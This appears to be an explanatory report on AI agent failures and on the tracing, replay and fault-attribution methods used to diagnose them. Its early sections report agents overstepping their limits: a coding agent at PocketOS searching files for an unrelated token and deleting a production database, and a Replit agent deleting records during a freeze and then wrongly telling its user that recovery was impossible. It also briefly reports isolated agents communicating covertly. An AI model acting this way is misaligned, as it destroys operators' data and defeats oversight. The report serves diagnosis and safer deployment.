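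Installing one Python library often installs others that it needs, so a team can run LiteLLM without having chosen it. FutureSearch published a tool for checking whether a project was exposed, and volunteers wrote scripts that search a company's build records for the two versions. The demand for these tools suggests that many teams could not say from memory whether they used LiteLLM, though nobody counted how many first learned that they did from such a search. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe because it fixed the exact version of every library in advance.

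### Are these ordinary access-control failures?

Companies had problems with hidden libraries and passwords that granted too much access long before they used agents. The Daily WTF, a website about programming disasters, described the poorly supervised agent as only one factor in the loss at PocketOS. In a forum thread started after the incident, one Railway customer remarked that people would be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Amazon likewise maintains that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused its outage.

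The post about the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April supports this objection, because it describes a person's mistake with the same result. The remedies support it too. Railway now delays every deletion through its API by 48 hours, whoever requests it. Peer review at Amazon and deletion protection at DataTalks.Club would also stop a careless employee. If a precaution works equally well against people and agents, a company can adopt it without first working out what agents are like.

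There is also no good evidence that agents make such mistakes more often than people. Amazon says it has seen no such evidence. Chandler cites 698 cases, collected by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, between October 2025 and March 2026, in which AI systems took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. But calculating a rate would also require the number of runs, and there is no comparable count for employees.

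The objection's claim that any script could have done the same is less convincing. A script for managing domains could have used Crane's token for years without touching a volume, because it would have contained only commands for domains. If it had encountered mismatched login details, it would normally have stopped with an error. The token's excess authority was a latent fault, like many in conventional systems, but triggering it took an agent that would search for a token.

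To do that, an employee sent to fix a login problem in staging would have had to search unrelated files for a key, use it for a purpose nobody had approved, and see no reason to ask a colleague first. An employee might have done so, since people do borrow passwords to finish a job. The customer of 13 April, by contrast, was already repairing the database and picked the wrong one of two volumes.

### Searching for a way round, at speed

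The agent's search follows from how a harness works. The harness passes error messages to the model like any other result, and the model proposes something else to try. Users want this persistence, because a coding agent that gave up at the first error would be of little use. But it also means the agent responds to a missing permission much as it does to a spelling mistake in the code, by trying to get past it.

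An operator therefore needs to know more about an agent's surroundings than about a script's. It is enough to know which operations a script performs, but if an agent can read files and run commands, the operator has to consider every operation permitted by every credential it can read. If a developer's laptop holds ten tokens and each allows 50 operations, the agent has 500 possible actions, although the task may need only three. The refund pipeline is safer in this respect because its orchestrator can call only the other four parts and cannot browse the shop's files. The team can therefore work out what the orchestrator can do by checking four sets of permissions. If the shop gave it a command line, the team would have to check every key stored on the machine.

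Abdelwahab makes the related argument that an agent's actions are only loosely connected to what someone asked for, and that people who make a mistake tend to stop and ask for help. Railway had a reason to emphasize how strangely the agent behaved, since its own API had carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. Still, the argument fits the events at PocketOS. It fits Amazon's outage less well, because no published account describes Kiro trying to get around an obstacle. Kiro reportedly chose a drastic repair that its permissions happened to allow.

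Speed made the search at PocketOS more dangerous. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Crane was watching the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing. The deletion took nine seconds, which is hardly enough time to read an unfamiliar command and work out what it will do. Fadilpašić (2026) reported another case in *'I broke something'*, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

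A script can delete files as quickly as an agent can, but the person who writes one chooses the commands in advance and can test them on a copy. An agent may choose a command and run it within a few seconds. An approval prompt can interrupt this if someone reads it properly, and Railway's 48-hour delay gives an operator time to undo the deletion.

### What a confession can establish

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed rules it said it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane described this as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many news reports repeated it as an admission of guilt.

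The model generated the reply from an input that would have contained the earlier conversation, the company's rules and a question from someone whose data was gone. An apology that lists broken rules is a very likely continuation of such a conversation, whatever led to the deletion. The model has no access to the computation that chose the command, and its input may or may not include its earlier reasoning. When it wrote that it had guessed, it may have been restating that reasoning or composing an explanation that fitted the outcome.

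Parts of the confession can be checked against a record of the session, which would show whether anyone had requested a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The agent's claim that it violated a rule is doubtful even as Crane quotes it. The rule forbids destructive *git* commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code), but the agent had sent a request to Railway, which the wording does not cover. Deleting a database certainly goes against the spirit of the rule, but the confession makes a gap in the instructions look like plain disobedience.

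An agent's account can also be wrong about whether lost data can be recovered. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that it had panicked and that rolling back the database would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, but he might have stopped trying if he had believed the agent.

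Accepting an agent's confession as the explanation for a failure can also lead a company to the wrong fix. If the agent deleted the database because it ignored its rules, the obvious response is to write stricter rules. Crane gave the confession prominence but argued instead that tokens and APIs have to enforce the limits. Finding out whether the agent ever considered that the volume might hold live data would require the trace of the run, which Crane's post does not include.

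## Agent traces and the tools that display them

Crane could have checked the agent's confession line by line against a trace of the session. Software records a trace during the run, so the trace does not depend on what the agent says afterward. Its usefulness for finding the cause of a failure depends on what the software recorded and how much of that a person can read.

### How software records a run

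Observability tools store a run as a tree of entries called spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a hand-off between agents, with its name, start and end times, status and a list of labelled details called attributes. It also holds the identifier of the span that started it, so a display tool can show the run as an indented outline, with a record lookup, for example, under the orchestrator that called it.

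The spans may come from several machines. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) explains that each operation passes identifying details to the next, which lets the tracing software join their spans into one trace. If a component fails to pass them on, the trace splits in two and someone has to work out that the halves belong together.

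Some tools put the recording code inside the agent's own program, for example in a wrapper that opens a span before a function runs and closes it afterwards. Others record from outside, at the network connection or in the operating system, and few systems do both. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that recording from inside is much more common. Recording from inside captures details such as which agent made a call. Recording from outside can catch activity in components that nobody set up for tracing, but it is harder to connect that activity to a particular agent.

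### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and the project behind it also supplies code to do this. Its conventions give each kind of span and attribute a fixed name, so that one company's viewer can display another company's traces. The database company Greptime (2026) points out that traditional tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating and invoking agents.

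| Span | Required, at least where available | Recommended | Recorded only if someone turns it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | operation, provider, model requested, type of any error | model that answered, tokens in and out, why the model stopped | instructions, messages sent, reply, list of tools |
| Tool call | operation, type of any error | name and description of the tool | arguments and result |
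| Agent invocation | operation, provider, agent's name and version, type of any error | model that answered, tokens in and out | messages sent |

Traces record the model requested and the model that produced the response in separate fields, so an operator may notice that a supplier has substituted one model for another, but only if the supplier reports a different name. The provider field is less reliable because some services forward requests to other companies' models, and the tracing software can then record only the most likely provider.

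The optional fields contain almost everything an operator would want to read after a wrong refund. OpenTelemetry leaves them off by default because prompts and replies are often large and may contain personal information. A team that installs tracing and never changes the settings will have a record of when each model ran, but not its prompts or replies. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the span.

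The conventions are unfinished, so names can still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still labelled them "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August. Older recording software is supposed to keep using the old names until someone switches it over, so two parts of one pipeline may label the same thing differently. A dashboard that searches for one label will then miss the other.

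Suppliers are adopting the standard anyway. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a feature that sends traces from its API, hosted agents and development kits to whatever viewing tools a customer already has. Engineers spend a lot of time writing the recording code for each new framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents writes this code and engineers review the plan and the finished code. If the reviewers overlook a missing span, every trace the code produces will lack it.

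### A wrong refund in which every step succeeds

Suppose the shop's rules require a person to handle any customer who has had three or more refunds in the past year. A customer who has had four refunds in that time requests another for a cracked mug. The lookup returns a record that is cut off before the list of past refunds, so the orchestrator's summary doesn't mention any. The policy checker then treats the customer as having had none.

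| Span | Seconds | Status | Content, if the shop records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Refund run | 0.0–8.9 | success | The customer's complaint and the final reply |
| 1.1 Orchestrator | 0.0–1.1 | success | Requests the customer's record |
| 1.2 Record lookup | 1.1–1.3 | success | Order, price of $8.40, delivery date; the text ends there |
| 1.3 Orchestrator | 1.3–2.7 | success | "Mug arrived cracked six days ago. Price $8.40." |
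| 1.4 Policy checker | 2.7–4.3 | success | "Approve: damaged, within 30 days, no earlier refunds." |
| 1.5 Orchestrator | 4.3–5.2 | success | Requests a payment of $8.40 |
| 1.6 Payment tool | 5.2–5.8 | success | Receipt for $8.40 |
| 1.7 Orchestrator | 5.8–6.6 | success | Requests a review |
| 1.8 Reviewer | 6.6–7.9 | success | "Pass: summary, ruling and receipt agree." |
| 1.9 Orchestrator | 7.9–8.9 | success | Tells the customer that the money is on its way |

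With the default settings, an engineer would see the first three columns, the names of the models and the token counts. From these, the engineer could tell that a policy check came before the payment, that the pipeline paid only once and that nothing timed out, but not what the amount or the ruling was. An alarm triggered by span errors would not go off, because every operation ended normally. The only clue would be that span 1.3 had slightly fewer input tokens than usual.

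If the shop records the content, the engineer can trace the words "no earlier refunds" to span 1.4 and see that neither the summary nor the record supports them. But nothing in the trace shows that the list of past refunds is missing, so the engineer has to know that a complete record includes one.

The trace also doesn't show what cut the record short. The database may have sent an incomplete answer, or the harness may have trimmed a long one to save space in the context window. If the tracing software copies the lookup's answer before the harness trims it, span 1.2 will look complete and only the input to span 1.3 will be short. OpenTelemetry also allows tracing software to shorten messages before storing them, in which case the orchestrator may have received text that is missing from the trace. To tell these possibilities apart, the engineer needs to know where in the program the tracing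 software records each message.

The shop could prevent this failure by having the lookup return an error whenever a record lacks a required field. The pipeline could then stop on that error, and the trace would contain a span marked as failed.

### Events nobody recorded

Automatic recording covers the operations its designers anticipated. Many tools run in a company's own code, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any tool calls the automatic software misses. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that logs usually include individual model and tool calls, but less often connect events across agents or record what permissions an action relied on. A trace of the deletion at PocketOS would probably have included the request to Railway, but it might not have shown Crane that a token for web domains could delete a volume.

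Operators can also mistake missing traces for a lack of activity. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The shop can guard against this mistake by comparing its traces with an independent record. If the payment company's statement lists 1,500 refunds and the traces contain 1,480, the pipeline issued 20 untraced refunds, or something else is using its credentials.

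Operators have little reason to record events they believe are impossible, so these may be the most serious omissions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents thought to be isolated had been communicating.

Recording from outside a program can capture events that its developers didn't foresee. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry announced version 1.0 of a tool that observes running Linux programs without changing their source code. For the shop, such a tool might reveal a connection to a service nobody had listed, but not which of the orchestrator's decisions led to it.

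### Why the model chose a step

A complete trace contains what the model received and what it produced. Some traces also contain reasoning that the model wrote before it answered. In the refund run, the policy checker's output included its reasons, so an engineer can see the false assumption. If it had returned only "Approve", an engineer couldn't tell from the trace whether it had assumed there were no earlier refunds or overlooked the rule about them.

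Even the fuller answer doesn't establish how the error arose. The model may have detected that the summary omitted past refunds and filled the gap with a favorable assumption, or it may have produced a phrase common in approvals. The shop could fix the first problem with an instruction to treat missing information as unknown, but that instruction might do little about the second.

Some tools try to reconstruct an agent's reasoning when it is missing from the trace. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe one called Watson, which infers a plausible line of reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. They distinguish this from reasoning the agent recorded, and operators should too, because a viewer could easily display both in the same format.

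### Replay and fault injection

The trace cannot show whether the policy checker would have sent the customer to a person if its input had included the four refunds, because that run never took place. An engineer can find out by replay, which means running a step again from its stored input with one thing changed.

The shop could give the policy checker the summary from span 1.3 twenty times unchanged and twenty times with the past refunds added, since a single changed answer could be chance. If the checker approves the original all twenty times and the complete version only once, the omission caused the approvals. If it still approves the complete version twelve times, repairing the lookup will not be enough. The test also requires the stored text, the same version of the model, and a substitute for the payment tool so that no money is sent.

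In fault injection, the engineer takes a run that works, breaks something in a test copy, and observes what the other parts do. For example, the shop could take 200 old cases, remove the past refunds from every record, and count how many customers the pipeline pays when it should have passed them to a person. This gives a rate for a whole class of failures, whereas a replay explains a single case.

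Seyedghorban and colleagues built llmmas-otel for this. It adds OpenTelemetry tracing to an existing pipeline and can introduce faults at the points it traces. It can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, make a tool time out or return malformed output, and simulate a network failure during a model call. The affected span stays in its usual place in the trace, with a label describing the fault, so an engineer can compare a normal run with a faulty one. To simulate the shop's failure, an engineer could make the lookup return malformed output or shorten the summary before it reaches the policy checker.

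The published trial tested only delays. Seyedghorban and colleagues ran 30 programming tasks five times each under three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay in the first model call of the planning phase, and a one-second delay in the first hand-off from planner to coder. In a demonstration pipeline with two agents, the model-call delay lengthened runs by an average of 1.05 seconds and the hand-off delay by 1.30 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system of agents that write software together, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2 seconds.

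Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the ChatDev figures as a small delay cascading through many later steps. The medians were much lower, at 13.9 and 6.6, so a few very long runs raised the averages considerably. A pause also doesn't change the text a model reads, unless it triggers a timeout or a retry. ChatDev's runs vary even without faults, and that variation may account for part of the extra time. An operator who injects faults needs enough fault-free runs to know how much the pipeline normally varies. The tool does not yet compare runs automatically, so someone has to examine the traces.

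### What practitioners say about their logs

In *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people at one multinational organisation how they debug multi-agent systems. Seven were developers, one was an engineering manager, two were research scientists, and two were experts in other subjects with limited knowledge of AI. All 12 found the existing tools hard to learn. One estimated that a newcomer would need a week to install the software and get started.

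Some developers lacked information that a trace should contain. One developer's team added print statements to the code, then had to add more when they found that some were missing. Developers in the same group had trouble assigning blame even when they had logs. One participant's team used ordinary code to lightly process each agent's output before passing it on, and could not easily tell whether the agent or the code was at fault. Another participant watched four servers in separate windows and saw no way to do the same with 50 agents. A third sometimes waited ten minutes for a run to finish before learning whether a fix had worked.

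In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers (a startup founder, two product developers and five doctoral students) for about 90 minutes each. The developers typically first worked out what the agents had tried to do overall, then searched for the failure, then read the surrounding steps to understand it. All eight found the first stage mentally demanding. One regularly had to infer whether the agents had carried out their own plan, because the logs did not record this. Another pointed out that a failed step may not matter if a later one makes up for it, so an engineer who stops at the first error message may fix the wrong thing.

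### Two trials of better displays

Both groups then built a viewer. XAGEN draws the agents, tasks and tools as a flowchart, lets people comment on results, and uses a language model to mark tasks that seem to have failed. Wang, Koh and colleagues tested it with eight people from their own organisation, who repaired two deliberately misconfigured pipelines, one for designing a web page and one for writing a literature review. For comparison, the participants also worked with raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial viewer.

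Participants rated XAGEN higher on all four questions about their experience, and liked the flowchart best. Some copied the judge's explanations into their revised prompts, and one thought its feedback was sometimes more thorough than their own. The trial did not measure how quickly or accurately anyone found a fault, or how often the judge was right. It is therefore evidence that people prefer a flowchart to dense text, but it can't establish that they understand their pipelines better.

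DiLLS shows a run at three levels: the overall plan, the actions within it, and the original log entries. It produces the first two levels by asking the agents questions during the run, such as whether they are making progress, and summarising the answers. Sheng and colleagues tested it on Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with an orchestrator and four specialist agents. They chose four questions Magentic-One had answered wrongly, one of which required finding a scientific article and counting the questions about dogs and about owners in its first table. Twelve developers each spent 20 minutes diagnosing one failure with DiLLS and 20 minutes diagnosing another with the logs in chronological order.

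| Measure | DiLLS | Logs in order of time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis, out of 5 | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Share of failures reported by all three people who saw the case | 58% | 20% |
| Share reported by only one of the three | 17% | 50% |

The differences in the number of failures and in confidence were statistically significant. DiLLS helped most with planning failures and skipped actions, which are hard to notice when reading one log entry at a time. Four of the 12 participants noticed kinds of failure they had previously overlooked.

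But the study had no answer key, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures were real. Participants may have agreed more because more of them found the real failures, or because they all followed the same markers, since DiLLS labels actions as completed or failed based on what the agents report about themselves. Participants also became more confident, which could mislead them if they were no more accurate. Other experiments have measured how accurately people and models locate a fault when the right answer is known.

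One participant did catch the agents misjudging their own work. After a change of plan, the agents reported progress even though they had again found only the address of the dog article, not the information in it. She looked more closely and concluded that they were ignoring what they had found under the earlier plan. Their mistaken self-assessment still helped her because she could compare it with the log.

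### Are plain-language steps easier to inspect?

Agents describe their steps in plain language, which can expose faults that are harder to see in conventional code. When a conventional program treats a missing list as an empty one, it usually gives no sign of this, and an engineer has to find the line that caused it. The policy checker, by contrast, wrote "no earlier refunds", which any support worker could question. The engineers in the snowstorm workshop had only slow servers and ordinary-looking measurements as evidence.

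When steps are readable, people who cannot program can also help, and Wang, Koh and colleagues observe that designers and analysts now configure such pipelines themselves. If an agent states its plan, its operator can compare the plan with what the agent did, which is how participants using DiLLS found skipped steps. A language model can search thousands of traces for a suspicious phrase, which would be much harder with the raw contents of a computer's memory. For a short run, such as a refund that takes ten spans, these are good reasons to think an agent is easier to inspect than the equivalent code. Most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed had runs of about that length.

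Longer runs are harder to read. Sheng and colleagues report that the logs of multi-agent systems often contain hundreds of exchanges. At 200 words each, 300 exchanges would total 60,000 words and take four hours to read at 250 words a minute. *The Signal in the Storm* (2025), from CNCF, an industry foundation for cloud software, warns that even in conventional systems, collecting more data can create an "illusion of control" while people become less able to reason about the system. Summaries shorten the reading, but the operator then depends on a model to include the important details.

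A readable step also describes only one run. Conventional code that turns a missing list into an empty one does so every time, but the policy checker might ask for more information when the next record has the same gap.

A readable explanation, like the agent's confession at PocketOS, may not be the real one. Fluent prose can also hide a fault. For example, "no earlier refunds" reads like something the policy checker looked up, although the checker had no access to the customer's record.

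## Finding the fault in a failed run

Even with a complete and accurate trace, the reader still has to work out which step caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. To test how well people or models do this, researchers collect failed runs, ask experts to label the step at fault, and check how often others give the same answer. Of all the research on agents, these experiments come closest to measuring how well anyone can diagnose a pipeline.

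### The earliest step that would have saved the run

Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with 184 logs of failed runs. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that software assembled automatically, and 58 from Magentic-One, the Microsoft system used in the trial of DiLLS. For each log, annotators named the responsible agent and the step where it made the "decisive error".

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state the definition formally. Let Z be 1 for a run that failed and 0 for one that succeeded. If τ is the failed run, let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step *i* and let the later steps unfold from there. The decisive step is

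i* = min { i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 },

the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

Suppose a customer of the refund shop bought two mugs at $8.40 each and reports that one arrived cracked. The right refund is $8.40, but the pipeline pays $16.80.

| Step | What happened | Effect of correcting only this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Record lookup | Returns two mugs at $8.40 each | Nothing to correct |
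| 2 Orchestrator | Writes in its summary that both mugs were cracked | Right refund |
| 3 Policy checker | Approves $16.80 on the basis of the summary | Nothing to correct, as it saw only the summary |
| 4 Orchestrator | Requests a payment of $16.80 | Right refund, if it rereads the customer's message |
| 5 Payment tool | Pays $16.80 | Nothing to correct |
| 6 Reviewer | Passes the case | Too late, because the money has gone |

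A correction at step 2 or step 4 would have saved the run, so the decisive error is at step 2.

Who&When's annotators read each log and judged what a correction would have done, without rerunning anything. Because agents behave differently from run to run, a correction often makes success more likely without guaranteeing it. The formula does not account for this.

The three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per log. If 1% of the shop's 2,000 daily refunds went wrong, finding the faults at that pace would take more than nine hours a day. The annotators marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, and experts needed several rounds of discussion to agree on the final labels.

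Models did badly on the benchmark at first. Jarmak reports that the best automated method in the original 2025 study identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of cases and the faulty step in 14.2%, and that some methods did worse than random guessing. A later method from the same year identified the faulty step in 36.2% of cases.

The agent at fault is much easier to identify than the step, because a log has only a few agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the Magentic-One logs, which involve 5.7 agents on average. The model identified the right agent in about 60% of the logs and the right step in 7%, so it often picked the right agent for the wrong reason. If the shop's team learns only that the orchestrator was at fault, they know which prompt to open but not what to change in it.

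### How often expert readers agree

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three systems, one of them a single coding agent. Each of their three annotators had at least a year's experience building and debugging such systems. Before any discussion, the Krippendorff's alpha for their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step.

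Alpha corrects for agreement by chance. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is how much the annotators disagreed and E is how much they would have disagreed with their labels shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random labelling. If shuffled labels would name different steps 95% of the time, an alpha of 0.64 means two annotators named different steps in about 34% of cases.

Chen and colleagues consider this moderate to substantial agreement. They say they divided the runs evenly among the annotators in the first round, but they don't state how many runs more than one person labelled, so the two figures may be based on only a few shared runs.

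Agreement was lower on longer runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 computer science students label failed runs that averaged 156 steps. On the 294 runs where the researchers could compare pairs of labels, the two students in a pair named the same role 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time.

In one of these runs, an agent choosing accommodation treated nightly prices as the total for two nights. Later planning steps used the wrong figure and later checks missed it, although one of these steps corrected a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities. The official answer is step 73, where the agent began recording prices this way. A reader who answered step 74, where the property it finally chose first appears, would have scored zero despite understanding the fault.

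Such near misses explain only some of the disagreement. If answers up to five steps apart count as the same, agreement rises from 40% to 50%. In 38% of pairs, the answers were more than 20 steps apart.

People agree much better on coarser questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators decided whether a failure was caused by the agent or by a defect in the task. Their agreement was 0.93 on kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.83. An operator may therefore reliably learn whether the agent was at fault long before anyone can locate the error.

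### What a reader loses without the inputs

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably find the fault from such logs. Their own traces also include each step's full input, along with information about the system such as its prompts, tools and code.

To measure the difference, they had GPT-4o search the same traces with some of this information removed.

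| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No information about the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Having the inputs helped most in finding the faulty step. In the example of the two mugs, a reader with only the outputs would see a summary about two cracked mugs and a payment that matched it. The reader could spot the mistake only by comparing the summary with the customer's message, which was an input. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out both inputs and outputs, so a reader would see even less.

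The model in this experiment also had the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. Without them, it found the right step in 26% of runs instead of 30%. Operators often lack this information because nobody has worked out the correct answer, such as the right refund, in advance.

Even with complete traces, early mistakes were hard to find. Many of Magentic-One's decisive errors came near the start, often when the orchestrator planned the work. The model located 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. An early mistake may have no visible effect until much later, and by then many other steps look wrong too.

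### Sorting failures into kinds

An operator who cannot identify the step that failed may still recognise the kind of failure. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent failures, lists 14 kinds, based on more than 1,600 traces. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) highlights MAST's finding that poor coordination and faulty system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. If that holds for the shop, many of its failures would continue even with a better model.

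*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that MAST can't be used to test whether a reader has found the right step, because it classifies a run as a whole. Agreement on a category also doesn't establish a cause. Jarmak describes another taxonomy, with 41 kinds of failure, on which the best automated judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.76. She considers this good evidence that the labels are reproducible, but not that they identify what went wrong.

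A published taxonomy may also miss the failures that matter most in a particular pipeline. An early version of Jarmak's taxonomy of failures in her own experiments left out the kinds that turned out to be the most common. She advises operators to read about 20 recent failures from start to finish and note the first mistake in each that changed the run's chance of success, then to continue to about 100 runs and group the notes into five to ten kinds. The sample should include apparent successes that nobody verified. No controlled study has tested this procedure, and 100 is a rule of thumb. But the procedure would give the shop's team a reason to read its own traces, which a published taxonomy would not.

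### Models as fault-finders in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, specialised methods were finding the right step about three times as often as the best method of the original study. Liao and colleagues trace the final error backwards through the steps that supplied its information, look separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and choose up to four suspect steps. A model then judges which step, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, or from a description of the failure if nobody complained, and similarly maps how the error spread. For long runs, Zhang and colleagues have a model summarise the log in segments, retrieve the original text of suspicious steps, and compare each with the instructions that preceded it.

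| Study | Runs | Model | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 126 automatically assembled teams | GPT-4o | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | 58 Magentic-One runs | GPT-4o | 32.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | the same 126 | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 51.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | the same 58 | Kimi-K3 | 31.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,140 long runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 of the long runs | Kimi K3 | 31.5% |

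The table gives each study's best result on those runs. Jiang and colleagues tried five models, and the others scored as low as 39.7% on the automatically assembled teams and 22.4% on Magentic-One.

The differences between methods are small. On the Magentic-One runs, Liao and colleagues' score corresponds to 19 of the 58 logs, and the previous best to 17. Their method also includes rules for dividing responsibility, for instance between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out, so some of the improvement may come from matching the benchmark annotators' conventions.

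Stronger models have not always been better at finding the fault. Jiang and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its accuracy, and in Liao and colleagues' tests GPT-4o beat three much newer models. But on the long runs, when researchers gave a model the whole log and asked for the fault, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step in 17% of 200 runs, compared with 7.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, so their scores may understate what models can now do.

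The models' scores look worse than they are because people also disagree about which step caused a failure. The models found the official step in 24% to 32% of long runs, but two students who read the same long run agreed only 40% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the students' answers were compared with each other, while the models' answers were compared with a label that experts had reviewed.

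Using several models doesn't remove the uncertainty. For *ReCast* (2026), researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to find the cause of 1,496 failed runs. The models were unanimous on 766, or 51%. A majority agreed on another 346, and a person had to decide the remaining 384. Jarmak cautions that even unanimous models may share a weakness, so their agreement on a step is a reason to check it first but does not establish that it caused the failure.

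A model can still save an operator time by narrowing the search. Jiang and colleagues also tested their method on 50 runs from telecommunications network operations, each with a user's complaint and one or more labelled causes. It named at least one true cause in 47% of the runs. But only about a fifth of the steps it named were causes, so an engineer would have to discard most of its suggestions. Jarmak would let models rank possible causes freely, but wants a named person to sign any verdict that changes a repair or decides who is accountable.

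### Missed causes and several right answers

When two readers disagree, one of them may have missed the cause, or the run may have more than one defensible answer. Zhang and colleagues' review suggests that many disagreements can be resolved. Two experts rechecked the original records wherever the students disagreed. In the end, the researchers excluded only 60 of 1,200 runs, because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support. But the experts were applying a fixed rule for choosing one step, which can produce a single answer even where several are reasonable.

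A failure often has several reasonable explanations, according to In and colleagues. They hired three experts through the freelance marketplace Upwork to examine 289 logs. The experts independently judged whether each step helped cause the failure and, if so, why and what the agent should have done. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should start with a web search faults an early decision to write code, while another accepts that decision and blames a later step.

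In and colleagues also found that a model asked several times for the cause gave a range of answers that matched the experts' well. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look bad by accepting only one answer. This is probably part of the explanation, but the conclusion goes too far, because a model allowed several attempts at any of several acceptable answers will score higher even if it understands the run no better. Their method of ranking steps is still useful to an operator, who can start with the steps that every reader blames.

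Researchers also define the fault in different ways. Chen and colleagues choose the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account which component was responsible for catching mistakes. Suppose the policy checker also received the customer's message and had instructions to compare it with the summary. Who&When would still place the decisive error in the refund for two mugs at step 2, where the orchestrator miscounted, while Chen and colleagues would place it at step 3, where the checker failed to catch the mistake. The two definitions lead to different repairs, and the shop might well want both.

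Some failed runs have no decisive error. Suppose the orchestrator counts two cracked mugs instead of one and the payment tool wrongly adds a $4 delivery charge, so the customer receives $20.80. Correcting only the count gives $12.40, and correcting only the charge gives $16.80. Neither is the right refund of $8.40, so the set in the formula is empty even though both faults are obvious. Engineers of conventional systems know this pattern well, because their incidents often have no single root cause.

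Replaying a run with a correction can settle some disputes, but it can take many replays. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, note that the number grows in proportion to the number of events tested. Testing one change at each step of a 150-step run, 20 times each, would take 3,000 replays. The type of change also matters. Deleting a message may have no effect even where rewriting it would have saved the run, so Cha and colleagues treat their replay results as dependent on the kind of change they made.

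Chen and colleagues replayed only the steps most likely to be at fault, up to three per run, and observed the three steps that followed each one. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30% to 33%. They didn't replay the runs to the end because many failures came from the design of the system, and even a good correction might not have made those runs succeed.

Researchers can also get a definite answer by causing the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen point and then introduced a fault, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. This removes most of the doubt about what caused each failure, but introduced faults may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise naturally.

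### When no agent is at fault

Attribution benchmarks measure how well the responsible agent can be identified, but Jarmak argues that the cause of a failure is sometimes not an agent. A fault can enter through outdated shared data, a permission that someone forgot to withdraw, or a check that nobody assigned. In one of her examples, a planner chooses an obsolete interface, another agent writes code for it correctly, and a third reports that the parts don't fit together. If the document index had supplied an old page, the planner that seems to be at fault chose sensibly from what it had, and rewriting its prompt would not help. Two agents can also make changes to the same file that are each valid but cause a failure when combined.

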